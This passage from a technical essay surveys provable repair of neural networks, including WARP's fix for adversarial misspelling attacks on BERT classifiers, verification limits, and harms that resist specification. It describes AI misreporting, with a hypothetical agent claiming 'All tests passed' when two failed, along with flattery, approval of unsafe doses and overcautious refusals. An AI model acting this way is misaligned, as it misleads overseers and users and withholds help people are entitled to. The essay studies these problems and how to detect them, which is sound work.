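$$-1 \le -0.5a \le -0.8, \qquad -0.2 \le -1.5a + 1.5b - 1 \le 0.$$

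Both are linear in $a$ and $b$, so the repair is a linear program, which existing software solves quickly. The smallest total change gives $a = 1.6$ and $b \approx 2.13$, with outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For units that follow a smooth curve instead of a bend, the decoupled network replaces the curve with its tangent at the original value, which again makes the problem linear. If no change to the chosen layer of the decoupled network can meet the requirements, the solver proves this.

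The new weights work only in the decoupled network. In the ordinary one, $b \approx 2.13$ would turn on the second unit at $x = 0.5$, making the output −0.73 instead of −0.8. Deploying the repair therefore requires storing and running both copies. The repair can also make a continuous function discontinuous. In this example, the repaired output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at $x = 1$.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, using 752 photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. SqueezeNet originally classified 18.6% of them correctly. In seven of its ten layers, the program found a repair that corrected all 752. It proved that no such repair existed in two layers and ran out of time on one. The repair with the fewest side effects took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points.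 Fine-tuning also corrected all 752, but it took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

For a list of inputs like this, anyone can confirm the repair by running the repaired network on each one. The linear program is useful because it finds the smallest change that works and detects when none exists.

### From single inputs to whole regions

Some specifications cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits should recognise a digit at every level of fog between a clear image and a foggy one, and it is impossible to test every level.

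If every unit in a network has a single bend like those above, the network's inputs divide into pieces, and within each piece the output is a linear function of the input. Repairing a decoupled network doesn't move the boundaries between the pieces. If a linear function stays within its limits at the corners of a piece, it stays within them throughout the piece, so the program only has to check the corners.

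Suppose the small network should give an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the program checks 1 from both sides because the output may jump there. Lowering $a$ to 0.8 is enough, since the outputs are then −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 on both sides of 1, and −0.7 at 1.5, which proves the condition for the whole interval.

For the digits, Sotoudeh and Thakur required correct answers along 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. This produced 16,024 corner points, and repairing the last layer took 18 seconds. Accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy on clear digits fell by 5.9 points.

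Fine-tuning depended heavily on its settings. It lost 31.4 points of accuracy on clear digits with one learning rate, but with another it reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lost only 3.2 points on clear ones, beating the provable repair of the last layer on both measures. However, fine-tuning guarantees nothing about fog levels between those in the sampled images.

The number of pieces grows rapidly with the number of inputs that can vary, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only for lines and two-dimensional slices. ACAS Xu, the aircraft system, has five inputs. One of its networks broke the rule that permits only "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices in 21 seconds, and it now provably satisfies the rule on those slices. The repair also corrected all but 290 of 5,466 other inputs that had broken the rule.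 A self-correcting network would enforce the rule for every input.

The "or" in the rule was another obstacle, because a linear program must satisfy all its constraints at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required, at each corner, whichever of the two permitted options the network already ranked higher.

### WARP and a repair by hand

Hsu and colleagues apply the same idea to language classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories. They test it on BERT and DistilBERT, two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. An attacker can often reverse such a classifier's answer by misspelling a word or replacing it with a synonym. Earlier provable repairs of transformers changed only the last layer, which has little room for adjustment when there are only two possible answers. Their method, WARP, changes the second-to-last layer, a 768-by-768 table of weights.

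The engineer supplies a repair set of misclassified texts and a remain set of texts whose answers should stay the same. For each text, WARP computes the score gap, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest of the others. A positive gap means that the answer is correct. It also computes how sensitive the gap is to each adjustable weight. Let $g_i$ and $a_i$ be the gap and sensitivities for text $i$ in the repair set, and $g_j$ and $p_j$ the same for text $j$ in the remain set. WARP then looks for the change $\beta$ that solves

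$$\min_{\beta,\,\xi} \ \frac{\rho}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad a_i \cdot \beta + \xi_i \ge \gamma_s - g_i, \qquad p_j \cdot \beta \ge \gamma_h - g_j, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The required gaps are $\gamma_s = 1$ for the repair set and $\gamma_h = 0.3$ for the remain set. The slack $\xi_i$ lets a repair temporarily fall short of its required gap, with a penalty, so that the program can make partial progress. The constants $\rho$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between keeping the change small and keeping the slack small. This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared length under linear constraints.

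A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose there are two adjustable weights and one misclassified text, whose gap is −0.2 and must reach 0.1. Its sensitivities are (1, 2), so the change has to satisfy $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 \ge 0.3$. The shortest solution divides the change in proportion to the sensitivities:

$$\beta = \frac{0.3}{1^2 + 2^2}\,(1, 2) = (0.06,\ 0.12).$$

This raises the gap by 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.3, as required. The combined change has length 0.134, compared with 0.15 for changing the second weight alone. Sotoudeh and Thakur's program for the small network above minimised the sum of the changes instead. Here, such a program would change only the second weight, because 0.15 is less than 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18.

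The repair must also keep the gap of a second text, which the classifier already gets right, at 0.3 or above. This text has a gap of 0.33 and sensitivities of (1, −1), so the change (0.06, 0.12) would lower its gap to 0.27. The shortest change that satisfies both conditions is (0.08, 0.11), which brings the two gaps to exactly 0.1 and 0.3.

WARP doesn't use a decoupled network, so the sensitivities are accurate only near the current weights. In the example, the misclassified text's true gap might be 0.07 instead of 0.1. WARP therefore runs the real network after each change, recomputes the sensitivities and solves the problem again. In Hsu and colleagues' main tests, this took four to six rounds.

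### What WARP's three guarantees cover

WARP guarantees that every text in the repair set has a gap of at least 1. It finishes successfully only after confirming this by measurement on the real network, so the result doesn't depend on the linear approximation. The guarantee amounts to a passed test on 47 to 108 texts, depending on the model and task.

WARP guarantees a gap of at least 0.3 for the remain set, but this guarantee rests on the approximation. When Hsu and colleagues checked the finished networks, 2 of 800 texts had a smaller gap for DistilBERT and 14 of 800 for BERT on one task. The classifiers still gave the right answer for all of them.

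The last guarantee is a robustness radius around each repaired text. Let $W$ be the repaired layer's weights and $W_c$ those of the last layer. The gap can change only so fast as the input to the repaired layer changes, and the product of the two matrices' norms, $L = \|W\|\,\|W_c\|$, provides a bound. The answer therefore stays the same for any change in that input no longer than

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{gap}}{2L}.$$

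But the input to this layer is a list of 768 numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text. An attacker who replaces one word can change all 768 numbers at once, so the guaranteed region may contain no other sentence.

Hsu and colleagues measured how far 1,207 unseen attack texts were from the nearest repaired text. For DistilBERT, the median distance was 36.9 radii, and only five texts were within 20 radii. Random changes to the 768 numbers typically had to be about 25 times the radius to change an answer, so Hsu and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more robust than the guarantee implies. The test with random changes is fairly weak evidence, because random changes in 768 dimensions seldom point in the most damaging direction.

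### Attacks and ordinary texts after the repair

Hsu and colleagues compared WARP with fine-tuning the whole network and with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. They applied LoRA to the same layer that WARP changes. The two tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. WARP and full fine-tuning corrected the whole repair set every time, while LoRA corrected between 46% and 92% of it. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unseen attacks, followed by the accuracy on ordinary texts outside both sets.

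| Task and model | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 22.3% / 98.2% | 56.7% / 97.5% | 50.2% / 93.6% | 69.0% / 91.4% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 23.2% / 98.5% | 60.0% / 98.0% | 56.7% / 93.8% | 64.7% / 92.7% |
| Inference, DistilBERT | 37.4% / 99.2% | 32.3% / 97.0% | 36.3% / 80.8% | 44.1% / 83.8% |
| Inference, BERT | 39.3% / 99.0% | 40.6% / 99.0% | 40.1% / 87.4% | 47.9% / 86.2% |

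WARP did best on unseen attacks in all four cases, but on the inference task it still did worse than a coin toss. It also damaged many ordinary answers. In the first row, it corrected the 108 texts in the repair set but gave wrong answers to about 170 of 2,000 ordinary reviews.

Accuracy on attacks is also a misleading measure. Repairing DistilBERT without a remain set reduced its accuracy on ordinary reviews to 0.8%. Since there are only two possible answers, the repair had reversed nearly all of them. Accuracy on unseen attacks rose to 79.5%, the best result of all, because the classifier had been wrong about most of these texts and reversing its answers made them right. A small change to the weights can therefore change the behaviour almost completely, and the remain set prevents this.

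With 2,400 texts in the remain set instead of 800, WARP reached 64.3% on attacks and 95.8% on ordinary reviews. That still compares well with LoRA's 56.7% and 97.5%, although LoRA learned from only the smaller set.

### Retraining until a verifier agrees

A proof that a network meets a specification is valid no matter how the network got its weights. A developer can therefore retrain the network and then try to prove that it meets the specification, as Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues did in *SpecRepair* (2021).

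SpecRepair first turns each rule into a function that is negative wherever the network breaks the rule. For example, one ACAS Xu rule is that "clear of conflict" must never be the least advised option. The original networks give the least advised option the highest score, so the function is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict". An optimiser searches for inputs that make the function as low as possible. SpecRepair then resumes training with a penalty for each violation it has found, and doubles the penalty for any that persist. When the search finds no more violations, the verifier ERAN tries to prove that none exist. If ERAN finds one, training continues.

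Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested 36 combinations of a network and a rule or set of rules, with a three-hour limit for each. SpecRepair succeeded in 28 cases and ran out of time in six, and ERAN's result was inconclusive in the other two. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on a median of 99.5% of random inputs. A competing tool, nRepair, succeeded in 29 cases, but its networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6%. All 28 of SpecRepair's successes involved the rule about the least advised option, and breaking that rule later turned out to be acceptable. SpecRepair failed in all three cases involving other rules.

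Image classifiers had to give the same answer when every pixel changed by up to 0.03. SpecRepair achieved this for each of 100 handwritten digits, one digit at a time, while the network's accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. It succeeded for 88 of 100 small colour photographs.

In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) replace the search with an exact calculation of every region where the network breaks a rule. They add examples from these regions to the training data and repeat until the network is safe and performs well enough. They report success on all their test cases, including a controller that lands a simulated rocket.

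When a developer has only examples of a fault, the repair needs to carry over to new examples, and a guarantee seems to help little with that. Ishimoto and colleagues compared PRoViT, a provable repair tool for image transformers, with their own tool, RepTran, which has no guarantee. RepTran selects a few hundred suspicious weights and searches for better values by trial and error. Across 18 types of misclassification, it corrected an average of 74.7% of the errors in new images. PRoViT's purely linear-programming version corrected about the same share on the problems it solved, but it broke 22% more correct answers than RepTran and failed to finish five of the 18 problems within half an hour. A version that began with some fine-tuning broke 20% fewer than RepTran but took 51% longer.

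RepTran also breaks a considerable number of correct answers. In its best case, it corrected the network's answers on 20 of 21 new images in which the network had confused one particular class with another, but it broke 0.9% of the correct answers, or roughly 80 images. A developer would accept this only if that one confusion mattered far more than other errors.

### Larger language models, without a proof

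All the models so far are tiny by current standards. *RESCUE*, which Liu, Yu and colleagues presented in September 2026, repairs language models with eight billion weights but offers no proof.

RESCUE starts from questions that the model answers wrongly and has another model correct each answer with as few changes as possible. It then looks for rows in the weight matrices that can be switched off to fix the wrong answers without changing the right ones. The search first uses the corrected answers, then lets the model answer freely with some rows switched off and rewards good results. Finally, RESCUE switches the rows it found back on and trains only those, which make up about 1.4% of the rows it considers.

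Liu and colleagues tested this on school mathematics and medical exam questions. The repair sets consist almost entirely of questions the model had answered wrongly, and RESCUE trained on three-quarters of them. The last column is an average over eight tests of other abilities.

| Model and subject | Repair set | Whole subject | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0% → 53.5% | 80% → 91% | 66.6% → 66.6% |
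| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 6.0% → 75.5% | 73% → 77% | 62.4% → 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 3.0% → 78.5% | 59% → 60% | 66.6% → 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 0% → 81.0% | 59% → 59% | 62.4% → 59.8% |

RESCUE left between 19% and 46.5% of the repair set wrong, whereas a provable repair either corrects every listed input or reports failure. In medicine, RESCUE corrected most of the listed errors but hardly improved the model's overall results in the subject.

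Its side effects were smaller than LoRA's. When Liu and colleagues used LoRA to repair Llama's mathematics, the model's accuracy across the whole subject fell from 73% to 50%, and its average for other abilities fell to 56.6%.

Some of the repairs depend on how a question is worded, so a user who rephrases a question may bring the error back. For one type of error, switching off the selected rows raised Qwen's accuracy from 2% to 93%. When Liu and colleagues reworded the same questions, switching off the same rows raised it only from 28% to 42%.

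### How large a network a program can verify

To verify a network over a whole region of inputs, a program has to account for every way the network's units can be on or off. Yang and colleagues note that in the worst case each additional unit doubles the number of sets to examine. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, but far fewer than $2^{300}$ combinations occur in practice, so verifiers can often finish. Still, SpecRepair's timeouts show that even networks of this size can be difficult. SpecRepair's digit classifier had 500 units, and the verifier considered only small changes to single images.

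Verifiers have improved since 2021, but provable repair still lags far behind the models people use. Hsu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that guaranteed repairs of inner layers had worked only on small, simple networks. Their method extends such repairs to BERT, but its guarantees cover only listed texts and tiny regions around them.

Language adds another difficulty because texts don't form a region whose corners a program could check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ texts of just three tokens. A verifier that can only submit texts and check the outputs may have to try them all in the worst case.

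*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way around this. A weighted automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. It computes a number for a text by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties, and could use them on a language model that had been translated into one.

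The translation first rewrites the transformer's attention step, which combines information from all earlier tokens, as a running average that the program updates one token at a time. It then builds a table of the model's outputs, with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending, and uses a standard approximation to compress the table into an automaton.

The obstacle is the size of the table. If beginnings and endings may have up to two tokens each, a vocabulary of 100,000 requires about $10^{10}$ rows and as many columns, or $10^{20}$ entries. Allowing one more token in each multiplies the number of entries by $10^{10}$. The method also covers only single-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried it on a real one. They expect any similar approach to face the same trade-off between accuracy and computing resources.

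### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Even a complete proof may not hold for the deployed neural network, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Ethereum largely avoids this problem because Solidity contracts calculate with whole numbers and every computer that runs a contract has to get the same result.

Rounding can undo the repair of the small network above, which sets $a = 1.6$ so that the output at $x = 0.5$ is exactly −0.8, the highest value allowed. Neural networks often use a 16-bit number format in which the closest value to 1.6 is 1.599609375. That value gives an output of about −0.7998, which breaks the condition. Minimal repairs are especially vulnerable to rounding because the smallest sufficient change usually stops exactly at the limit. The software that solves the linear program also rounds its numbers.

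The order of additions can also change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and software, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on two machines.

An engineer can require a safety margin, as WARP does with its gap of 1. For a proof about a whole region, the margin must exceed the largest error that rounding could cause anywhere in that region, and errors can grow from layer to layer. Companies often compress a model's weights to eight or four bits to save memory. This changes almost every weight, so the proof no longer applies to the network in use. The company can run the compressed network on the inputs again if the repair covers only a list of them, but if it covers a region, a verifier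 must prove the condition again for the compressed weights, using the arithmetic of the machine that will run them.

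## Harms for which no repair template can be written

Both proofs about a network's weights and checks on its outputs need a written condition. For some harms, nobody can write a condition that a program could test on a given output. In each of the following cases, one of the premises for extending the Solidity guarantee to learned systems fails.

### A wrong dose

A program can easily answer some questions about doses. The American label for Extra Strength Tylenol, a painkiller, allows two 500 mg caplets every six hours and at most six caplets in 24 hours. Given a record of what someone has taken and when, a program can apply these limits exactly. Language models often fail to do so. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 questions about common painkillers to eight models, which approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini approved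 2,000 mg twice a day because the total stayed within a general limit of 4,000 mg a day, although each dose was twice the permitted single dose.

A template could block that answer. But 42 of the 230 questions lacked a deciding fact or called for clinical judgement. One person had taken 500 mg of paracetamol, which hadn't worked, and asked whether to take another 500 mg without saying how long ago the first dose was. A program can prompt for the time, but its answer then depends on the reply.

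Hospital doses are harder to check. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots in mid-2025 for antibiotic doses for three critically ill patients with failing kidneys. The chatbots' agreement with doses from the research literature averaged 63%, but scores varied with the reference used. Claude's agreement was 69% with the researchers' own reading of the literature and 28% with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. A checker built on either source would reject doses that the other supports. Experts often recommend a range because there is little evidence about such patients. Newer chatbots may well do better, but the checker would still lack an agreed correct dose to compare their answers with.

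Even where the rule is clear, the checker needs the patient's details. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a rule that older adults should receive less of the painkiller tramadol if their kidneys clear under 30 millilitres of blood per minute. It shows that a model can apply this rule to a patient with a value of 52, who doesn't need the reduction. A program could correct the mistake by comparing the two numbers, but only if it had the patient's laboratory result.

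### Flattery

If a chatbot calls a user's business plan excellent, whether that is flattery depends partly on the plan and partly on what people mean by "flattery". *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of attempts to measure sycophancy, concludes that the term has no systematic definition. Only one of the studies it covers used human raters, and they judged the model's overall performance, not whether it seemed sycophantic.

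*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a measure, based on people's ratings, with three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness was associated with negative perceptions of the chatbot, but excitement was associated with positive ones. A repair that removed everything with a high score would therefore remove some of what people like.

The scale can show that one chatbot flatters more than another, but it doesn't define which praise is forbidden. Until someone does, a program has no condition to check. A company could set its own rule, such as requiring the chatbot to name a weakness whenever it praises a plan. The chatbot could then follow the rule and still flatter the user by writing that the plan's only weakness is that it is too modest.

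### A knowingly false statement

Suppose an agent reports "All tests passed" when two tests failed. It may have misread the results, or it may have read them correctly and written the opposite. A program that compares the report with the test log can correct it in either case, which is often all the user needs. But a rule against lying covers only the second case, and a checker that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two. They differ in what the model represented when it wrote the sentence, and that information is somewhere in the numbers the network computed.

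Someone who has the weights could train a detector on those internal numbers. It would need reliably labeled examples of knowing falsehoods, which are hard to get for the same reason. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and record what happens inside it, but a lie that nobody requested may look different, so the detector could also be wrong.

### Unequal treatment

The bank with two loan applicants could guarantee equal treatment by running its model on both versions of each application, because the versions differ in one known entry. Suppose instead that the model approves 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women whose finances are similar overall. Each of the 52 refusals to women may look reasonable by itself. A program could equalise the rates by reversing 12 of them, but it could not identify which 12 from any single application. Equal approval rates are a hyperproperty, so no single output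 violates the requirement.

Free text makes the problem worse. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes a complex plan to reduce a company's costs and subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. Such a plan might recommend dropping clients who work part-time without ever mentioning sex. This could have much the same effect as excluding clients by sex, but there would be no entry for a program to swap.

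### Harmless pieces

A hospital's chatbot is allowed to give out statistics but not information about individual patients. A visitor asks how many patients on a ward are over 90, and the answer is one. The visitor then asks how many patients over 90 on that ward take HIV medication, and the answer is also one. Neither answer names anybody, but anyone who knows which patient is over 90 now knows the diagnosis.

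Both answers satisfy the condition, but the harm still occurs. A monitor that stores earlier answers could block the second one, but only if it handles both questions and links them. Two visitors could avoid this by asking one question each and sharing the answers. The monitor could treat all visitors as one person, but it would then refuse a growing number of ordinary questions.

### Refusal as a template

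There is one edit that seems to fit nearly all of these cases. The program replaces the output with "I can't help with that", which contains no dose, no praise and no patient count. The template has no blanks to fill in. What it needs is a detector $D$ that decides when to apply it:

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} \text{refusal} & \text{if } D(x, y) = 1, \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a refusal is always allowed, the repair is trivial, and the repaired output satisfies the condition for every input exactly when $D$ is sound, meaning that it flags every violation. The whole difficulty is then in detection, because building a sound $D$ requires answering the same questions about kidneys, flattery and intentions as before.

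Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests would lead to a harmful answer, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful answers, lets five through and refuses 1,998 harmless requests, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. A detector that flags every request would let no harmful answers through, but the system would be useless, like a contract that cancels every transaction.

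Better engineering can improve the detector, but there is a limit to what it can guarantee. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter can tell from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and can't access the model's internals. The proof uses contrived models to show that this can happen, so we can't use it to estimate how often a filter on an ordinary chatbot will fail.

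A refusal can also cause harm. If a chatbot declines to discuss loans with one group of customers more often than with another, the refusals themselves treat the groups unequally. Someone who asks about a second dose of a medicine and gets no answer may take it anyway.

Many systems therefore pass doubtful cases to a person. Since January 2026, Doctronic has been piloting an AI system in Utah that handles requests to renew prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, which is about 9% of all requests. They also wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before agreeing to 9% of the recommended renewals, or about 6% of all requests. A stricter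 detector would recommend fewer renewals without enough information, but it would also make more overcautious referrals.

### Measuring what a proxy misses

A more moderate reply is that a checkable proxy can replace the exact condition if it is close enough. For example, "the dose matches the existing prescription" can stand in for "the dose is right for this patient". ContractFix also relies on proxies, and they work well for reentrancy. Whether a given proxy is adequate depends on how far it is from the harm, which a developer can measure.

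The developer draws a random sample of outputs that passed the check and has qualified people judge whether each one is harmful. This gives the rate of misses. A second sample, from outputs that failed the check, gives the rate of false alarms. Reviewing only the failures would give no information about misses.

Under Doctronic's plan, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and the company then samples 10% of later ones at random (Fortune, 2026). Even if all 250 are right, the true error rate in that category could still be as high as 1.2%. If it is one in 1,000, the next 10,000 renewals would contain about ten errors, and the random sample would have a 35% chance of missing them all. Sampling measures common errors well but can easily miss rare ones, which may be the most serious.

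The reviewers also need better information than the proxy has. In Utah, the physicians used the information the AI system had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If that information omitted a recent kidney problem, the system and the physician could make the same mistake. The 91% agreement therefore shows how closely the system matches a physician who has the same information. To measure how well it avoids actual harm, someone would have to give the reviewers the full medical records of a sample of patients, or track what happened to those patients.

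Tools that correct factual errors face a similar difficulty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built a system that splits an answer into single claims, retrieves evidence and estimates the probability that each claim is true. A language model then rewrites the answer using the evidence against the false claims. In one example, the share of supported claims rose from 42% to 93%. But the program that found the errors also scored the corrected answers, so an error it missed would not lower the score.

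The developer should measure the miss rate on outputs sampled from the complete system, and measure it again after each change. If a model rewrites its output until the check passes, as in the repair loops for generated code, the miss rate can become much higher than without the rewriting.

Even flattery has usable proxies. A developer could write a program that uses questions with known answers to test whether a chatbot keeps a correct answer when the user objects. People could then rate the conversations that passed, using the Social Sycophancy Scale. If many still scored high on obsequiousness, the developer would know that the proxy covers only part of the problem.

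### Narrowing the task

Restricting what a system may do can also make a harm specifiable. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system in the pilot may not issue new prescriptions or change a treatment. It can only renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a drug that a licensed professional has already prescribed. A wrong dose is then any dose other than the prescribed one, which a program can detect with a simple comparison.

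This settles the matter only if the old prescription is still right. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full medical record with a dispensing record, which shows what pharmacies have supplied. The dispensing record may not show that the patient's kidney function has declined, that the patient has become pregnant or that a hospital has stopped the drug. These changes matter most in treating chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

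The office's main answer is to narrow the task further by allowing the system to renew prescriptions for only about 190 common drugs. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The office argues that the missing records matter less for the drugs that remain.

Deciding which drugs belong on the list takes clinical judgement, and the first version needed correction. After members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It also proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners and send any patient who reports them to a physician. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. This is a good use of narrowing,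 because the system can act only once a fact that the checker lacked is on file.

Each restriction also excludes some people. The office considered limiting renewals to patients who provided their medical record or agreed to an appointment with a clinician working with Doctronic. It decided against this, partly because many patients have no regular doctor (22% of adults in Utah, by one estimate) and could gain the most from the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of these steps and record why any decline.

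After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is weak evidence that the system is safe on its own, because physicians still had to authorise every renewal. The restrictions can also loosen over time. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned, according to TechTarget, that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny. A proof that covers renewals would not cover a later version that adjusts doses.

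Narrowing a system's task works less well when the task itself requires the judgement that causes trouble. A chatbot that only gives a shop's opening hours has little chance to flatter anyone, but a writing tutor has to assess the student's essay and may flatter the student in doing so.

### Deleting doubtful claims

When no program can decide a condition, people may still be able to judge a sample of cases. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such a sample into a bound on how often errors occur. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to remove false claims from GPT-4's answers. The method works as follows:

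1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A program gives each claim a confidence score. It may, for example, generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
3. For a set of calibration questions, people mark every claim as true or false.
4. For each calibration answer, the program records the highest score of any false claim. Deleting all claims up to that score would leave only true ones.
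5. The program sorts the recorded scores and picks one as the threshold. In new answers, it deletes every claim that does not score above the threshold.

Let $n$ be the number of calibration answers and $\alpha$ the share of new answers that may still contain an error. The threshold is the $k$th smallest of the recorded scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 calibration answers and a permitted error rate of 10%, $k = \lceil 101 \times 0.9 \rceil = \lceil 90.9 \rceil = 91$, so the program takes the 91st smallest score. If that score is 3 and a new answer has claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the program keeps the claims that scored 5 and 4.

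The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It has a $91/101$, or 90.1%, chance of being no higher than the 91st calibration score, in which case the program deletes every false claim. Using the 90th score would reduce that chance to 89.1%.

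Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem requires the calibration and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 101 cases is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the model or the quality of the confidence scores, though the program deletes more when the scores are poor. The sample size also limits how low the target error rate can be. At 0.5%, the formula gives $k = 101$, but there are only 100 scores, so the program has to delete everything.

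The guarantee is weaker than a verified patch because it covers a share of many answers, not any particular one. It also requires much less. For doses, experts would have to settle 100 cases in advance rather than every case as it arises. For flattery, it could bound the rate of whatever the raters had marked as flattery, even if other people would mark it differently. It offers little help with the bank's approval rates, because a single decision can't be marked on its own.

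### Correct because empty

The original results were encouraging, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Mohri and Hashimoto marked the claims in 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three kinds of question. For short biographies, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 30% to 80% and deleted roughly half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share from 78% to 93% and deleted about a quarter of the claims.

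In a mathematical solution, a true step may depend on one that the program has deleted. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method so that the remaining steps are coherent as well as correct.

A more basic problem is that an empty answer counts as factual, because it contains no false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that receive reference documents with each question. At strict targets, many answers were empty or uninformative. Using larger models to score claims did not reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did about as well as a large language model, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

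*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports current figures for agents that search for evidence before they answer. The study set a 95% target and used three collections of questions. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model and questions | Answers that still contain a claim | Of these, fully supported | All answers that are non-empty and fully supported |
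|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36.5% | 95.2% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 89.1% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2% | 95.6% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 38.7% | 93.3% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21.0% | 91.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60.2% | 94.6% | 57% |

With the method, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions count as free of error, comfortably above the target, but this includes the 83% that have no content. Another 15% are fully supported, and the remaining 2% are not. Without the method, 65% were fully supported and 35% were not. Losing this many answers to reduce errors may be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a quiz.

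Rehman and Yeh had only 60 questions in each collection and used 30 at a time for calibration. With 30 cases and a 95% target, the formula selects the highest of the 30 scores, so a single confident mistake can set the threshold for everything else. A larger calibration set would probably leave more answers intact. The model that wrote the answers also judged which claims had support, so the guarantee is relative to that model's judgement.

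Other methods may lose less than deleting claims from a finished answer does. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes one that instead favours answers whose claims all have high confidence. It met the target and produced more useful answers than deletion, especially where claims depended on one another.

### When settings, topics or users change

The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases, and even a change to the model's settings can break it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports tests of eight small models at different temperatures (how randomly tokens are chosen) and levels of weight compression. The questions came from the same source throughout, but calibration under one setting did not reliably carry over to another. A company that compresses its model to save memory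 therefore has to calibrate again.

A change of topic can do more damage because the guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose 80% of the questions to a medical chatbot concern common drugs and 20% concern rare ones. After deletion, 98% of the answers about common drugs are free of error, but only 58% of those about rare drugs are. The average is 90%, as promised. If a hospital adopts the chatbot and half the questions there concern rare drugs, the average falls to 78%, although the chatbot is no worse on either topic.

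Chen and colleagues observed such failures when they set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's answers. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced up to half the true claims with plausible falsehoods, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. An operator would also need to know roughly how many falsehoods to expect.

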